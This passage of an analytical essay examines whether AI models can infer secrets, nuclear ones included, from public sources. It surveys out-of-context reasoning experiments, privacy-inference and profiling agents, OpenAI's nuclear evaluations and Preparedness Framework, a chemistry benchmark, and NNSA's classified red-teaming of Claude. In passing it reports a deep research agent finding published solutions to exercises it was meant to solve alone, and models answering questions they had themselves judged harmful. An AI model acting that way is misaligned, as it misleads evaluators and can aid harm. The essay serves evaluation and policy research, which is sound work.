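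Government studies can disappear in the same way. Langer had also wanted an imaginary Soviet estimate of what the United States *intended* to do, and the CIA commissioned one from outside experts. They had the Yale Report to work from, but Kent calls the result a disappointment. The agency filed it without making copies, and few people have heard of it. It is one of the rare recorded failures, and it suggests that plans are harder to infer from public sources than equipment is. Kent mentions it only because he was describing the more successful half.

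Secrecy can also hide successes. A foreign service that reconstructed an American secret would not announce it, and an agency that found one of its own secrets exposed would have good reason to keep quiet. The famous cases therefore can't show how often reconstruction works, and it is unclear whether they make success look more or less common than it is.

### From a paper result to a working capability

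Even with a correct design, a country would still have much to do before it had a weapon. An appendix to the Livermore summary estimated that a plant to produce bomb material would typically cost a small country $60 million in 1960s prices, plus about $10 million a year to run with several hundred employees. The physicists had assumed that specialized factories and a laboratory would be available, so they did not have to build them, staff them, or hide them from foreign intelligence.

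Frank also doubted that documents alone could transfer the necessary skill. After the war, many people believed the bomb had a secret that would fit on a few sheets of paper. Frank granted that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but said most technical people thought knowledge and understanding were much harder to pass on. The National Security Archive connects this with tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by working alongside others who have it. If Frank was right, the experiment left out some of the hardest work, because the physicists never had to make anything.

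A paper design may still save a government from dead ends, and a machine shop could apparently have made the parts of the Livermore weapon from the physicists' final report. Decades later, Selden thought that a terrorist group could build a bomb if it was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources, but he did not claim that a design would be enough.

The gap is much narrower for the kind of information in the Yale Report. A foreign general who wants to know where American units are stationed can use a mostly accurate list as soon as he has it. He doesn't need a factory, only a way to tell which entries are wrong. If Kent's guess was right, about one in ten were.

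## Experiments on AI inference with facts that are safe to know

Hardly anyone who could check the famous human reconstructions of secrets was free to say whether they were right. Researchers who study AI avoid this problem by testing models on facts they already know and may discuss, such as the name of a city or the age of a volunteer. They can then mark every answer, repeat the experiment, publish the mistakes, and compare the model with people or with guessing. The drawback is that someone still has to argue that the results apply to classified facts.

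In some of these experiments the hints are in the training text, so the model must have worked out the fact before it is asked. In others, researchers give the model the hints with the question or let it search for them. The difference matters to a developer who has removed from the training text every document that states a secret, because a model may still infer the secret from the remaining text or from what it reads while answering.

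### A city known only by its distances

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues tested whether a model could piece together a fact censored from its training data. They gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos invented labels, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5, training it a little further on text that gave only distances and compass directions between the labelled cities and other places. A single distance puts a city somewhere on a large circle, so the model had to combine several.

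The researchers took steps to keep the model from answering from memory. The labels were random numbers, so no earlier document could have linked them to a place. The reference cities were all at least 2,000 kilometers away, because a nearby city would have revealed the answer. The researchers also altered each distance by up to 200 kilometers so that the model could not match it to a memorized figure. They repeated the training ten times with new labels and wording, and their questions to the model did not include any of the distances.

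When asked which city a label stood for, the model gave the right name 56 percent of the time on average. A model that had learned which five cities were in use, but not which label stood for which city, would have scored about 20 percent. The tested model could also use what it had inferred. When offered five dishes, four of them from countries near the right one, it assigned 57 percent probability to the correct local dish.

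For comparison, the researchers put up to 200 of the same distances directly into the prompt, without any extra training. GPT-3.5 then did no better than the baseline. This suggests that the successful models inferred the city during training, rather than recalling the distances and working it out when asked. It does not show that training is a better way to make inferences, because the researchers did not let the model reason in writing and did not try to get the best results from the prompting method.

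GPT-4, a stronger model, did much better on the city questions in five runs. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 guessed Istanbul, even after the researchers supplied distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. The researchers therefore chose famous places, so the 56 percent applies only to answers the model was already inclined to give. A secret is often the less obvious answer. If a government had put a facility in a small town because nobody would think of it, the model's bias toward famous places would help keep the facility hidden.

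Another of their tasks involved coins that landed on one side either 70 or 80 percent of the time. Telling the two apart with 90 percent confidence takes at least 122 flips, and each training document contained only one. When asked, every model favored 80 percent, which was wrong for those trained on the 70 percent coin. But those models favored it less strongly than the ones trained on the 80 percent coin. The researchers could use that difference to correctly identify which coin 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models had been trained on.

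The model also had far more hints than it would for a real secret. Each city had 5,045 training items, all relevant and roughly accurate, and the model had little else to learn. Treutlein and colleagues thought models of that time were unlikely to make the more complex inferences that would matter for safety.

### What later experiments have added

Owain Evans, who led the project, calls this ability out-of-context reasoning, because the reasoning does not appear in the text the model is working with. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, gives the example of asking a model who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born and requiring an immediate answer. The model has to link two facts without writing down the year. A set of 2025 results by Ryan Greenblatt, which Evans describes as a notable update on past work, includes models linking two or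 three facts in this way. Evans also acknowledges that researchers often do not know for sure whether a model worked out an answer or memorized it, so they look for questions whose answers are very unlikely to be in the training text.

Other results support this, with limits. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, found that training a model on 90 harmless biographical details was enough to make it take on the identity of a historical figure, though no single detail identified him. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* tests simpler logic. For instance, the experimenters trained models on the facts that A is smaller than B and B is smaller than C, then asked about A and C. The models mostly beat chance but did not reason consistently. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, attribute both correct inferences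 and hallucinations to the same tendency to associate ideas that appeared together in training. If they are right, a model that connects scattered facts well may also connect unrelated ones.

A reader of public sources also has to decide which ones to believe. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) summarizes experiments in which models learned more from sources that other training text supported than from sources it contradicted. An intelligence analyst does something similar when rumors and official notices disagree.

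The most useful later study for judging the city experiment is *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The researchers repeated several of these tasks on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. They found that fine-tuning had often just added nearly the same set of numbers to the model's internal activity each time, which pushed the model toward one general concept. They could train such a set of numbers directly and get the same effect. They hypothesize that the model already had the concept and that training only steered the model toward it.

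On this account, the model recognized Paris, a city that appeared thousands of times in its training data, rather than piecing together a description of an unfamiliar place. Many secrets also have an answer that comes from a list of known things, such as which town will host a meeting. An unpublished design is different, because the model may have no existing concept to be steered toward. Treutlein and colleagues found that a model could learn to describe an arithmetic rule as specific as "add 883", which it is unlikely to have seen often, but the rule still relies on the familiar concept of addition.

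Wang and colleagues also found the city result fragile. When they adjusted every layer of Gemma, the model learned almost nothing it could use to answer questions about the hidden city. Adjusting a single middle layer worked somewhat better. The 56 percent score comes from one model and one training method, so a developer cannot assume that another model would score the same.

### Personal details from online comments

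People who post under a pseudonym also leave scattered hints about facts they have not stated. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, collected 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments written between 2012 and early 2016. They asked nine models to infer eight attributes, including location, age, occupation and income. In one illustration, a commuter complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers use that maneuver.

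GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5 percent of the attributes, and one of its first three was right for 95.2 percent. It did best on sex, at 98 percent, and worst on income, at 63 percent. Llama 2 7B, a small open model, got 51 percent right overall. The researchers estimated that the models cost about a hundredth as much as human labelers and took a 240th of the time. The labelers spent roughly 112 hours on the profiles, or 13 minutes each, and unlike the models, they could use search engines and see which forum each comment came from.

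The researchers wrote the labels that served as the answer key, without asking the Reddit users. The 85.5 percent therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers, who could be wrong in the same way as the model. Correct inferences that the readers had missed received no credit.

The researchers also rated how hard each attribute was to infer, from 1 to 5. About three-quarters of the 1,184 labels were in the two easiest levels, where the writer had often more or less stated the fact, and only 89 were in the two hardest. Much of the overall score therefore reflects ordinary reading rather than inference. A second test measured inference better. The researchers used a commercial tool to remove every place name and similar detail it could detect, and GPT-4 still inferred location with 55 percent accuracy, down from about 86 percent. The model relied on local slang and other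 habits that the tool did not recognize as sensitive, much as harmless records can reveal a secret under the mosaic theory.

The comments were years old and public, so GPT-4 might have seen them in training. Staab and colleagues checked and found that the models had memorized only a few common web addresses and quotations. Even a model that had memorized a comment would still have had to infer the writer's age from it.

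### Agents that search for themselves

In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent, a system in which a model searches the web and decides what to read next, so researchers no longer had to supply the text. They gave it the names and employers of 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part, and compared it with human experts doing the same job.

The human experts found about 15 facts per person in 18 minutes, all of them correct. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent produced about 96 facts, 93 percent of them correct, in 21 minutes and for less than $3. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, it produced about 70 facts at 92 percent accuracy in five minutes, but refused to profile 30 percent of the people. With GPT-4.1, it found slightly more facts than with Gemini, but a fifth of them were wrong. In their summary, Chen and colleagues claim more than 90 percent accuracy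 within ten minutes for under $3, which combines the cost they report for Gemini with a speed Gemini did not reach.

At 93 percent accuracy, about seven of Gemini's 96 statements about each person were false, and someone acting on the profile would not know which ones. The agent still found nearly six times as many true facts as the experts did, but the experts' list needed no further checking.

The models were fairly clearly not reciting their training text in these tests, since without web access most of them got no facts right and the best got 7 percent. But they may have simply retrieved facts from the web rather than inferred them. Chen and colleagues divide facts into those that a page states outright, those that a reader can infer from a single source, and those that a reader can infer only by combining several sources. Their accuracy figures pool all three, so a job title copied from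 a university website counts as much as a conclusion that no page states. The researchers also chose scientists with unusually long public records, to test a near-worst case.

A second study checked the agent's profiles against a better source, the people being profiled. Thirty volunteers from a range of occupations reviewed their own profiles and confirmed 92 percent of the facts. The agent was using GPT-4.1, which had scored only 79 percent on the scientists, so the volunteers may have been more lenient than the researchers. For one volunteer, the agent combined individually harmless posts to work out a weekly routine in two cities, the location of the family home, and a rough level of wealth. The volunteer confirmed all of it and was shocked, because no single source contained it. This is the clearest case of reconstruction among the profiling results, but a single case doesn't show how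 often the agent would succeed.

The volunteers could judge only the claims the agent made about them. The study has no full list of facts the agent could have found, so it measures how often the agent's claims were correct but not how many facts it missed. A government worried about a particular secret would want to know both.

### How much of a score is guessing

Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, argues that the usual way of scoring such tests mixes up different things. If a researcher compares a model's answers with the private truth, the score depends on how much the public record gives away, how well the model reads it, and how lucky the model is where the record is silent. Al Ameen writes this as

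accuracy = L × R + G

where L is the share of questions whose answers the record supports, R is the share of those that the model gets right, and G is the share of all questions that it gets right without support.

Suppose the public record supports answers to 20 of 100 questions. A model infers 15 of those answers correctly and guesses right on 30 of the other 80 questions. It scores 45 percent, but two-thirds of its correct answers are luck. A more careful model that answers only when it has evidence would score 15 percent, although it has inferred just as much about the secrets.

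To see how much guessing can add to a score, Al Ameen wrote 128 questions about 16 invented companies, each with a public record and a hidden file of true answers. The questions covered topics like pending takeovers, debts and hiring plans. Giving the most common answer to each question, without reading anything, was right in 479 of 1,842 cases, or 26 percent. Four language models that read the whole record and could decline to answer got between 55 and 212 right. For 56 of the questions, none of the six systems he tested, including two versions of his own, gave a correct answer for any company. With 16 invented people, the same kind of guessing was right 53 percent of the time.

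Most of the points earned by luck came from cases where no takeover was announced. Few companies are about to be taken over, so "no" is usually correct, and a company doesn't announce that nobody is buying it. The same would be true of many questions about secrets, since a model that always said a country had no covert program would be right about most countries in most years.

Asking the models for evidence did not solve the problem. When they supported an answer with an exact quotation, the answer was right 49 to 73 percent of the time, excluding answers the marking program could not settle. Blind reviewers then checked whether the quotation established each correct answer. It did for 65 percent of one model's correct answers, about 30 percent for two others, and 3 percent for the last. The rest were mostly good guesses with a relevant-looking sentence attached. This supports the concern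 that a model can write a plausible derivation for an answer it reached some other way. The models did much better after Al Ameen added articles that plainly stated many of the facts. Quotations then established 48 to 90 percent of the correct answers they accompanied.

The study is limited because Al Ameen worked alone, invented the companies, and developed his own system on them. He has not had people label which answers the record supports, so the 56 unanswerable questions are an upper limit. A better reader might answer some of them, and the number fell from 61 when he added the latest system. But the formula does not depend on his companies, and it helps interpret the earlier results. Staab and colleagues labelled only what a person could infer from the comments, so nearly all of their questions had support in the text. Their scores therefore depend less on lucky guesses, but nobody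 checked their answer key against the truth.

Al Ameen also tested how to hide a fact. He took 188 facts that each appeared in only one sentence and replaced each sentence with a true but vaguer one. Afterward, none of the four models could find any fact it had found before. He calls this an easy case because nothing else in the record supported those facts. In the profiles of invented people, he gave some facts a second source, and deleting one source did not hide any of those facts from his own system.

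### Columbia's work on declassified documents

Declassified information is the closest safe substitute for a state secret. In the early 2010s, the historian Matthew Connelly and a group of data scientists at Columbia University started the Declassification Engine, a project that used statistics to study official secrecy in large numbers of released documents. They gathered documents that agencies had released more than once with different passages blacked out. When a later version restores a passage, researchers can use it to check an AI's guesses about what was blacked out in the earlier one. This works only for secrets the government no longer keeps. The test also becomes harder to use over time, because newer models may have been trained on the later version.

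The project's best-known measurement is of a different task, predicting whether officials had classified a document. In 2016 Renato Rocha Souza, Connelly and two colleagues published *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets*, a study of nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s. They trained programs to make this prediction from a cable's text and other features. The programs identified 90 percent of the classified cables with fewer than 11 percent false positives. Cables about international negotiations or military operations, and those between senior officials, were more likely to be classified.

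These programs predicted the markings on cables they were given and did not reconstruct any information. The State Department has since trained models on its own reviewers' decisions for much the same purpose. The markings were also an imperfect standard for judging the programs. Among the errors, the researchers found many cables that officials seemed to have classified needlessly and others that officials should probably have protected, so a program that disagreed with the marking sometimes made the better judgment.

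Still, a program that can identify what officials tend to hide could help someone decide where to look for secrets. Connelly's 2023 book, also called *The Declassification Engine*, opens with a meeting at a large foundation where he had applied for a grant. The foundation had hired lawyers, including a former general counsel of the NSA, to consider whether he could be prosecuted under the Espionage Act. They feared that his team might produce unreleased information by combining documents the government had released. The legal doubt was serious enough to threaten his funding, even though he had only proposed research on old diplomatic records, most of which fell outside the born-secret rule, whereas Howard Morland had been sued over a finished article about nuclear weapons.

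### What carries over to weapons and security secrets

These experiments show that models can infer facts nobody told them, and can do so with few resources. Testing whether they could do the same with a real secret depends partly on how well the tester can rule out memory. Treutlein and colleagues could rule it out because they invented the labels. A tester can't separate a real secret from its earlier mentions by giving it a new label, and a few stray mentions may be enough for a model to learn it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes how researchers in 2019 trained the early model GPT-2 on English documents and were surprised to find that it had learned some basic French, because short French passages had slipped into otherwise English pages. If a few leaked sentences slipped into a training set the same way, a model might seem to have deduced a secret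 that it had read.

Most of the researchers could also find out whether their models were right, whereas an official who knows a secret can't confirm it. The people they profiled also had less reason to hide than a government does. Chen and colleagues had their subjects' consent, and the Reddit users, who weren't asked, had posted their comments publicly. A government may remove the one document that matters, much as Al Ameen removed single sentences, or publish something false. Neither Chen's team nor the team that profiled the Reddit users set out to test people who were planting false clues, so their results probably overstate how accurately a model could infer secrets that someone is actively protecting.

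Other differences mean the old results underestimate what current models can do. GPT-3.5 had to name the city without searching or reasoning in writing, and current models can do both. No published study appears to compare a model's score on harmless facts with its score on real secrets, so it is unclear whether the overestimates or the underestimates are larger. AI companies' question sets on nuclear topics are closer in subject to real secrets, but uncleared staff have to know the answers, so those can't be classified either.

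The profiling experiments are most comparable to inferring classified information when the secret is a simple fact about people or places. Working out where an unannounced meeting will take place is much like working out where a volunteer's family lives. Both facts leave traces in people's travel, spending and habits, and either is useful as soon as someone knows it. The profiling results are therefore a reasonable warning that AI could infer secrets of this kind.

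These experiments are much weaker evidence about weapons. A model that names a hidden city has finished the task, but a correct weapon design may not include the practical skill needed to build it, which James Frank doubted documents could convey. None of the experiments asked anyone to build, repair or operate something using what the model had inferred. Doing so in a harmless field would measure practical use rather than inference, and a high score on hidden cities would be little help in predicting the result.

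## What AI companies test without access to secrets

AI companies can ask their models about nuclear physics and nuclear security without using classified documents. OpenAI described such tests in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. It gave two sets of nuclear questions to o1, a model released in 2024. In early 2025, it gave the same questions to o3-mini, a smaller model, and to deep research, an agent that browses the web and writes reports.

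### Two sets of questions

OpenAI tests its models on two private sets of nuclear questions, both written by Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at MIT. The larger set has 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering, mostly on topics that matter for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The smaller has 87 questions that require expert or tacit knowledge, connections between fields, and extra calculations. OpenAI's o3-mini system card includes a sample question and answer from a biology test but none from the nuclear tests.

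OpenAI reported that o3-mini did roughly as well as o1 on the larger set and about 10 percent worse on the smaller one. With web access, deep research answered 74 percent of the smaller set correctly, the highest score of any model tested. OpenAI reported that deep research beat o1 by 3 percent on the larger set.

These differences are small for tests of this length. Three percent of 222 questions is about seven. If the 87 questions are a fair sample of what an expert might have asked, the margin of error on the 74 percent is about nine points either way. OpenAI compared its models with human experts on several biology tests but reported no human score for the nuclear sets, so it is hard to tell whether 74 percent is better than a good graduate student would score.

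For o3-mini, OpenAI added an open-ended test. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, recruited ten radiological and nuclear experts to look for ways the model could help someone make a weapon. They questioned a version that had not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. Of their 123 conversations, the experts rated 61 Low risk, 54 Medium and eight High. Reviewers later lowered all eight High ratings. When OpenAI gave the prompts from those eight conversations to the finished model, it mostly refused, and every response was rated Low.

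Free conversation is better than a quiz for finding reconstructions, because an expert can follow a promising answer with another question. However, OpenAI describes second reviews only for the High ratings. Those reviews could catch false alarms, but not a dangerous answer that the first expert had rated too low. Experts working from public knowledge would be especially likely to underrate a real reconstruction, since they couldn't tell a correct secret from any other claim they couldn't confirm.

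OpenAI based its nuclear assessment of deep research on the two question sets alone. For biology, it also brought in outside experts, who thought that o1 was good at gathering relevant knowledge but that deep research could connect different sources and apply them in new ways. They found no answer that was both novel and technically feasible. Connecting and applying sources in this way is the ability that matters most for reconstruction, and experts have little chance to notice it in a multiple-choice test.

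### "Limited by what we can test"

OpenAI concluded that neither o3-mini, with its safeguards, nor deep research could meaningfully help anyone develop nuclear or radiological weapons. In both system cards, it said this assessment was "limited by what we can test". It had used no classified information or Restricted Data, so it could not properly assess certain steps in making a weapon. It wrote that a comprehensive evaluation would require the Department of Energy's involvement. The department's Los Alamos National Laboratory helped assess o1's reasoning, a much broader subject than nuclear weapons. Anthropic has turned to the NNSA to test its models for nuclear risks.

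In the two cards, OpenAI rates each model Low or Medium for cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, and persuasion. The nuclear sections also depart from OpenAI's usual practice, because they contain no rating, only the company's stated belief and the warning about its limits.

In the deep research card, OpenAI also based its conclusion on the fact that the material for a nuclear weapon is tightly controlled, expensive and difficult to conceal. This is a good reason to think that a chatbot won't enable an ordinary person to build a bomb. But it would be just as good a reason if the model had scored 100 percent, so it isn't evidence of whether the model could reconstruct a secret.

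### Why the scores don't settle the question

A multiple-choice question includes the right answer among its options. If each of the 87 questions had four options, a model that could answer 57 of them and picked at random on the other 30 would score about 74 percent. Someone trying to reconstruct a secret has to produce the answer without a list of options, then decide whether to believe it.

Keeping Hecla's questions private also prevents models from looking them up online. OpenAI had seen deep research find published solutions to hacking exercises that it was supposed to solve by itself. The agent's success rate on professional-level exercises fell from 29.6 percent to 17.7 percent when OpenAI excluded the attempts in which it had found hints or solutions online. After that correction, web access made no clear difference. Even when the questions are private, a model may still remember an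 answer from a textbook.

The smaller set comes closest to testing reconstruction, because some of its questions require connecting different fields. But the single score for all 87 questions combines those with questions that need only an obscure fact. Even a separate score would show only that the model can reach conclusions that an author without access to secrets had already reached.

A quiz on public facts can rank models in the wrong order for their ability to work out a secret. Suppose that working out a secret requires five public facts and the insight that they belong together. One model recalls each fact 90 percent of the time but makes the connection only 10 percent of the time. It would do very well on the quiz but work out the secret only about 6 percent of the time. A second model recalls each fact only half the time, so its quiz score would be mediocre. But if it can search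 the web, find each fact 95 percent of the time, and always make the connection, it would work out the secret 77 percent of the time.

The example is exaggerated, since models that know more usually reason better too, and a very weak model would fail at both tasks. A high score on nuclear questions is therefore some reason for concern, but it can't replace a test in which the model has to combine the facts.

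A low score can also reflect a refusal. On OpenAI's long-form questions about biological threats, the safeguarded version of deep research scored zero on the steps that involve physically making a weapon, because it declined to answer. The version without safeguards, which had no web access, scored above 20 percent in every category. OpenAI tests versions without safeguards for this reason, and it treats even their results as lower bounds, since better prompting or tools might raise the same model's scores.

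*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the think tank CSIS, proposes that tests of dangerous capabilities focus on how much risk a model adds beyond the tools a particular actor already has. The tester has to name the harm, the actor, and the bottleneck that the model eases, and then measure the change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise. Neither of OpenAI's question sets attempts this. An uncleared tester who tried would be unable to identify the bottleneck if the actor's missing piece were a secret, because the tester wouldn't know it either.

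### Nuclear risk in OpenAI's later frameworks

In April 2025, OpenAI changed how it handles nuclear and radiological risk, making it a research category in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework divides dangerous capabilities into tracked categories, which the company measures when it releases a major model, and research categories, which its staff study and review from time to time. The tracked categories are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

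OpenAI tracks a capability only if it can describe a plausible route to severe harm and build tests that measure how close a model is to enabling it. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021. The testing requirement is the most likely obstacle to tracking nuclear risk, since OpenAI had just said that it couldn't test parts of the subject. The requirement makes some sense, because a threshold that nobody can measure is of little use in deciding whether to release a model, but it has the awkward result that OpenAI promises less regular testing for a danger it finds hard to test.

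If a model proves able to help with a nuclear threat, the framework calls for stronger safeguards in consultation with the US government, "accounting for the complexity of classified information handling". OpenAI thus expects to need officials for the response, but it does not say how staff without access to secrets would recognize such a model.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) shows the effect of the new categories. The company organized its capability tests around the three tracked categories, none of which is nuclear. It treated the model's reasoning version as highly capable in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. This precaution was reasonable, but it depended on a defined level of danger, which OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached. The framework defines no such levels for research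 categories.

OpenAI has also written a *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks under one heading, with three tiers of severity. It defines the second tier by the help a model gives to novices making known biological or chemical threats, and illustrates the third with a biological agent. On nuclear weapons, OpenAI states that much of the necessary information is classified and that their development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context". A regulator who learns that a model is in the lowest tier can therefore infer something about its knowledge of biology but very little about its nuclear knowledge.

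Testing is much easier in cybersecurity, where testers can check a model's answers by aiming an attack at a computer and seeing whether it works. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because a model called Astra had come close to the highest danger level for hacking. OpenAI gathered more evidence, ran more tests, and announced on September 1 in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level.

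Two days later OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and on September 9 it added a caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The caution was about tests of whether the model behaves as intended, but it applies more strongly to nuclear secrets, because testers can't ask some of the questions that might produce a failure.

### The Frontier Model Forum's alternative

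Other companies face the same obstacle. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, held a series of workshops on the problem with a disarmament center in Vienna. According to the resulting report, *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (January 2026), AI developers lack realistic and detailed information about threats and weaknesses, so they struggle to work out how harm might occur, design effective tests, or decide what result should count as dangerous.

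The experts at the workshops said that progress was hard without extensive nuclear expertise and access to highly classified information. The Forum therefore studied whether AI could help someone steal nuclear material or sabotage a civilian nuclear facility, rather than whether it could help someone design a weapon. It thought this would "effectively" avoid the problem of secrecy.

There is a good argument for the change. The Forum holds that the main bottleneck for a malicious actor is getting high-quality nuclear material, not hazardous knowledge. If so, physics questions test the less important part of the problem, and stronger protection for the material would help no matter what information the models can provide. The Forum suggests that testing and strengthening the security of facilities may be a better focus than testing models.

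The argument works best for terrorists and criminals. A government that already has suitable material, or can produce it, has passed that bottleneck, and a correct design might save it time. Judge Warren worried about this in the *Progressive* case, where he had a medium-sized nation in mind. Studying the security of facilities doesn't measure this risk. It also can't show whether a model could reconstruct the data that Congress made secret from birth, or the many state secrets unrelated to nuclear material, such as an intelligence service's plans.

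Changing the subject doesn't avoid secrecy either. The Forum acknowledges that much of the critical information about security procedures and weaknesses at nuclear facilities is sensitive or classified, depending on the country. To check whether its model had correctly inferred something about a plant, an AI company would have to ask the plant's operator or a government, and both would have reason to keep the answer secret.

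Reconstruction is the first of three dangers the Forum lists. Its experts thought AI might gather scattered public information about a facility and draw new inferences from it, reducing the skill and effort an attacker needs. The other two dangers were help with planning an attack and with deceiving staff. The Forum notes that all three depend on finding and combining information. The civilian nuclear industry has long been open with the public about safety, and the Forum thinks this may have carried less risk when people had to request documents and read them one at a time. American officials make a similar argument when they classify a compilation.

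The experts identified these dangers in discussion and did not measure how well any model performs. The Forum calls its list preliminary. It wants future tests to use no sensitive or classified information, and it expects nuclear experts to tell AI developers about credible threats without revealing the details. That would help developers ask better questions, but they would still lack the details needed to grade the answers.

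The Forum also considers having developers remove certain information from models or use content classifiers to flag worrying conversations, and having the nuclear industry publish less. The Forum is unsure which further measures are needed, or whether AI companies or the nuclear industry should take them. Better tests would help with that choice by showing whether models mostly repeat a few sensitive documents or infer the same facts from many ordinary ones.

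### A public benchmark in chemistry

Chemistry is another field where the same knowledge can serve research or weapons, but uncleared experts can check far more of the answers. In October 2026, Scale AI announced DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions that it developed under an agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body. The government had recently renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Chemists wrote questions that could come from either an honest researcher or someone planning harm, and reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked them (Sehwag, 2026, *Introducing DualChem*). Government experts helped decide the benchmark's scope and question types.

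More than 30 leading models scored about 50 percent on average, and the best scored about 67 percent. Scale also tested people, and those with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored around 32 percent on their own and around 48 percent with a model's help. This comparison makes the chemistry scores much easier to interpret, and OpenAI's nuclear cards contain nothing like it. People with AI help did no better than the average model alone and much worse than the best one, which suggests that a model's own score is a poor guide to how well people do with its help.

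The comparison still does not meet CSIS's standard. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the baseline as what the person already knows. Someone planning harm would also have a search engine and a library, so the extra 16 points may overstate what AI adds.

Scale's other main finding was that models often identified a question as potentially harmful and then answered it anyway. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research, told FedScoop that this surprised her most. She had expected models to refuse more often when they identified high risk and little benefit. The models' judgments of how dangerous a question was also matched the experts' only weakly. If the same is true of nuclear subjects, a company can't rely on a model to detect when it has put together something sensitive. A reconstruction would be harder to detect than a dangerous recipe,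 since every fact in it may look harmless.

Like OpenAI, Scale keeps its questions private so that models can't learn them in training. Max Fenkell, who runs its government relations, told FedScoop that people could trust the results only if the models had never seen the data. He also said the government had chosen chemistry, and that Scale could "easily" build similar tests in any other field officials cared about.

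That seems too optimistic for nuclear secrets. For DualChem, Scale could find plenty of chemists to write the questions, check the answers and take the test, and it could publish the scores. With help from government experts, it could probably also produce a good nuclear test on public material, with the human comparison that OpenAI's sets lack. But DualChem was reliable because its reviewers could tell which answers were right, and Scale would need reviewers with security clearances to do the same for secret answers.

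## Classified testing of Claude by the US nuclear weapons agency

NNSA, the US nuclear weapons agency, already employs the kind of cleared reviewers that Scale AI would need for a test on nuclear secrets. In April 2024 its staff began questioning Claude, Anthropic's language model, on a computer system approved for top-secret work. They could recognize a correct secret if Claude produced one, but neither NNSA nor Anthropic has published whether it did. The only performance figures from the partnership are for a content classifier, an AI filter that flags worrying conversations about nuclear weapons.

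### A copy of Claude in a top-secret cloud

Anthropic disclosed the tests in November 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, NNSA tested Claude 3 Sonnet and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June, in a pilot program due to run through February 2025. Anthropic prepared the model for government use through its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, a cloud computing company. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, in a top-secret environment.

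Taking the model to the testers removes several of the obstacles that stop an AI company from testing for secrets by itself. An NNSA expert can put a secret in a question, or read an answer that may contain one, without the question or answer leaving a system approved for classified information. The expert can also tell which part of a half-right answer is wrong and follow up on it. The experts who questioned OpenAI's o3-mini worked without classified information, so they couldn't do this.

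However, neither partner could identify a reconstruction alone. NNSA could confirm that a secret answer was correct, but only Anthropic has the training data needed to check whether Claude had memorized a leak. Checking would require either telling Anthropic's engineers what to search for or copying an enormous amount of training text into NNSA's cloud. Neither partner has described doing either.

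Some Anthropic employees may have clearances that would let them help with NNSA's tests. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a lawsuit over Anthropic's later break with the government, records that a Defense Department agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. A facility clearance allows a company to support classified projects, but each employee must also have a personal clearance and a need to know. The public doesn't know which employees, if any, read the test transcripts.

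Axios reports that Anthropic did not disclose the pilot's findings because the testing was sensitive, but planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organizations so they could run their own tests. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that NNSA staff had spent a year red-teaming its models and that the work was continuing. The announcement did not include any findings about what the models could do.

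It is hard to infer anything from NNSA's silence. The agency would have wanted to keep testing and say nothing if Claude had revealed something alarming. But even if Claude had revealed nothing, NNSA would have had reason to test the next model, and announcing the result would have told a hostile government not to bother with this one. Anthropic kept selling the models in the meantime, which suggests that officials found no danger they thought required withdrawing them. Claude may still have reconstructed classified information, since officials could have asked for a filter instead of a withdrawal.

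### A list that NNSA could share

The partners then built that filter. According to Anthropic, reconciling the needs of a national security agency and a private company was harder than the technical work. NNSA had to keep some information classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so neither could hand over its material for the other to check.

NNSA staff used what they learned from red-teaming to write a list of risk indicators, or signs that a conversation may be about developing nuclear weapons rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic. Anthropic turned it into a classifier, which works like an email spam filter.

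To test the classifier without using real conversations, Anthropic took example prompts from NNSA and generated hundreds of synthetic ones, some concerning and some benign. It did not need the secrets behind the indicators to do this. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose staff checked that the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

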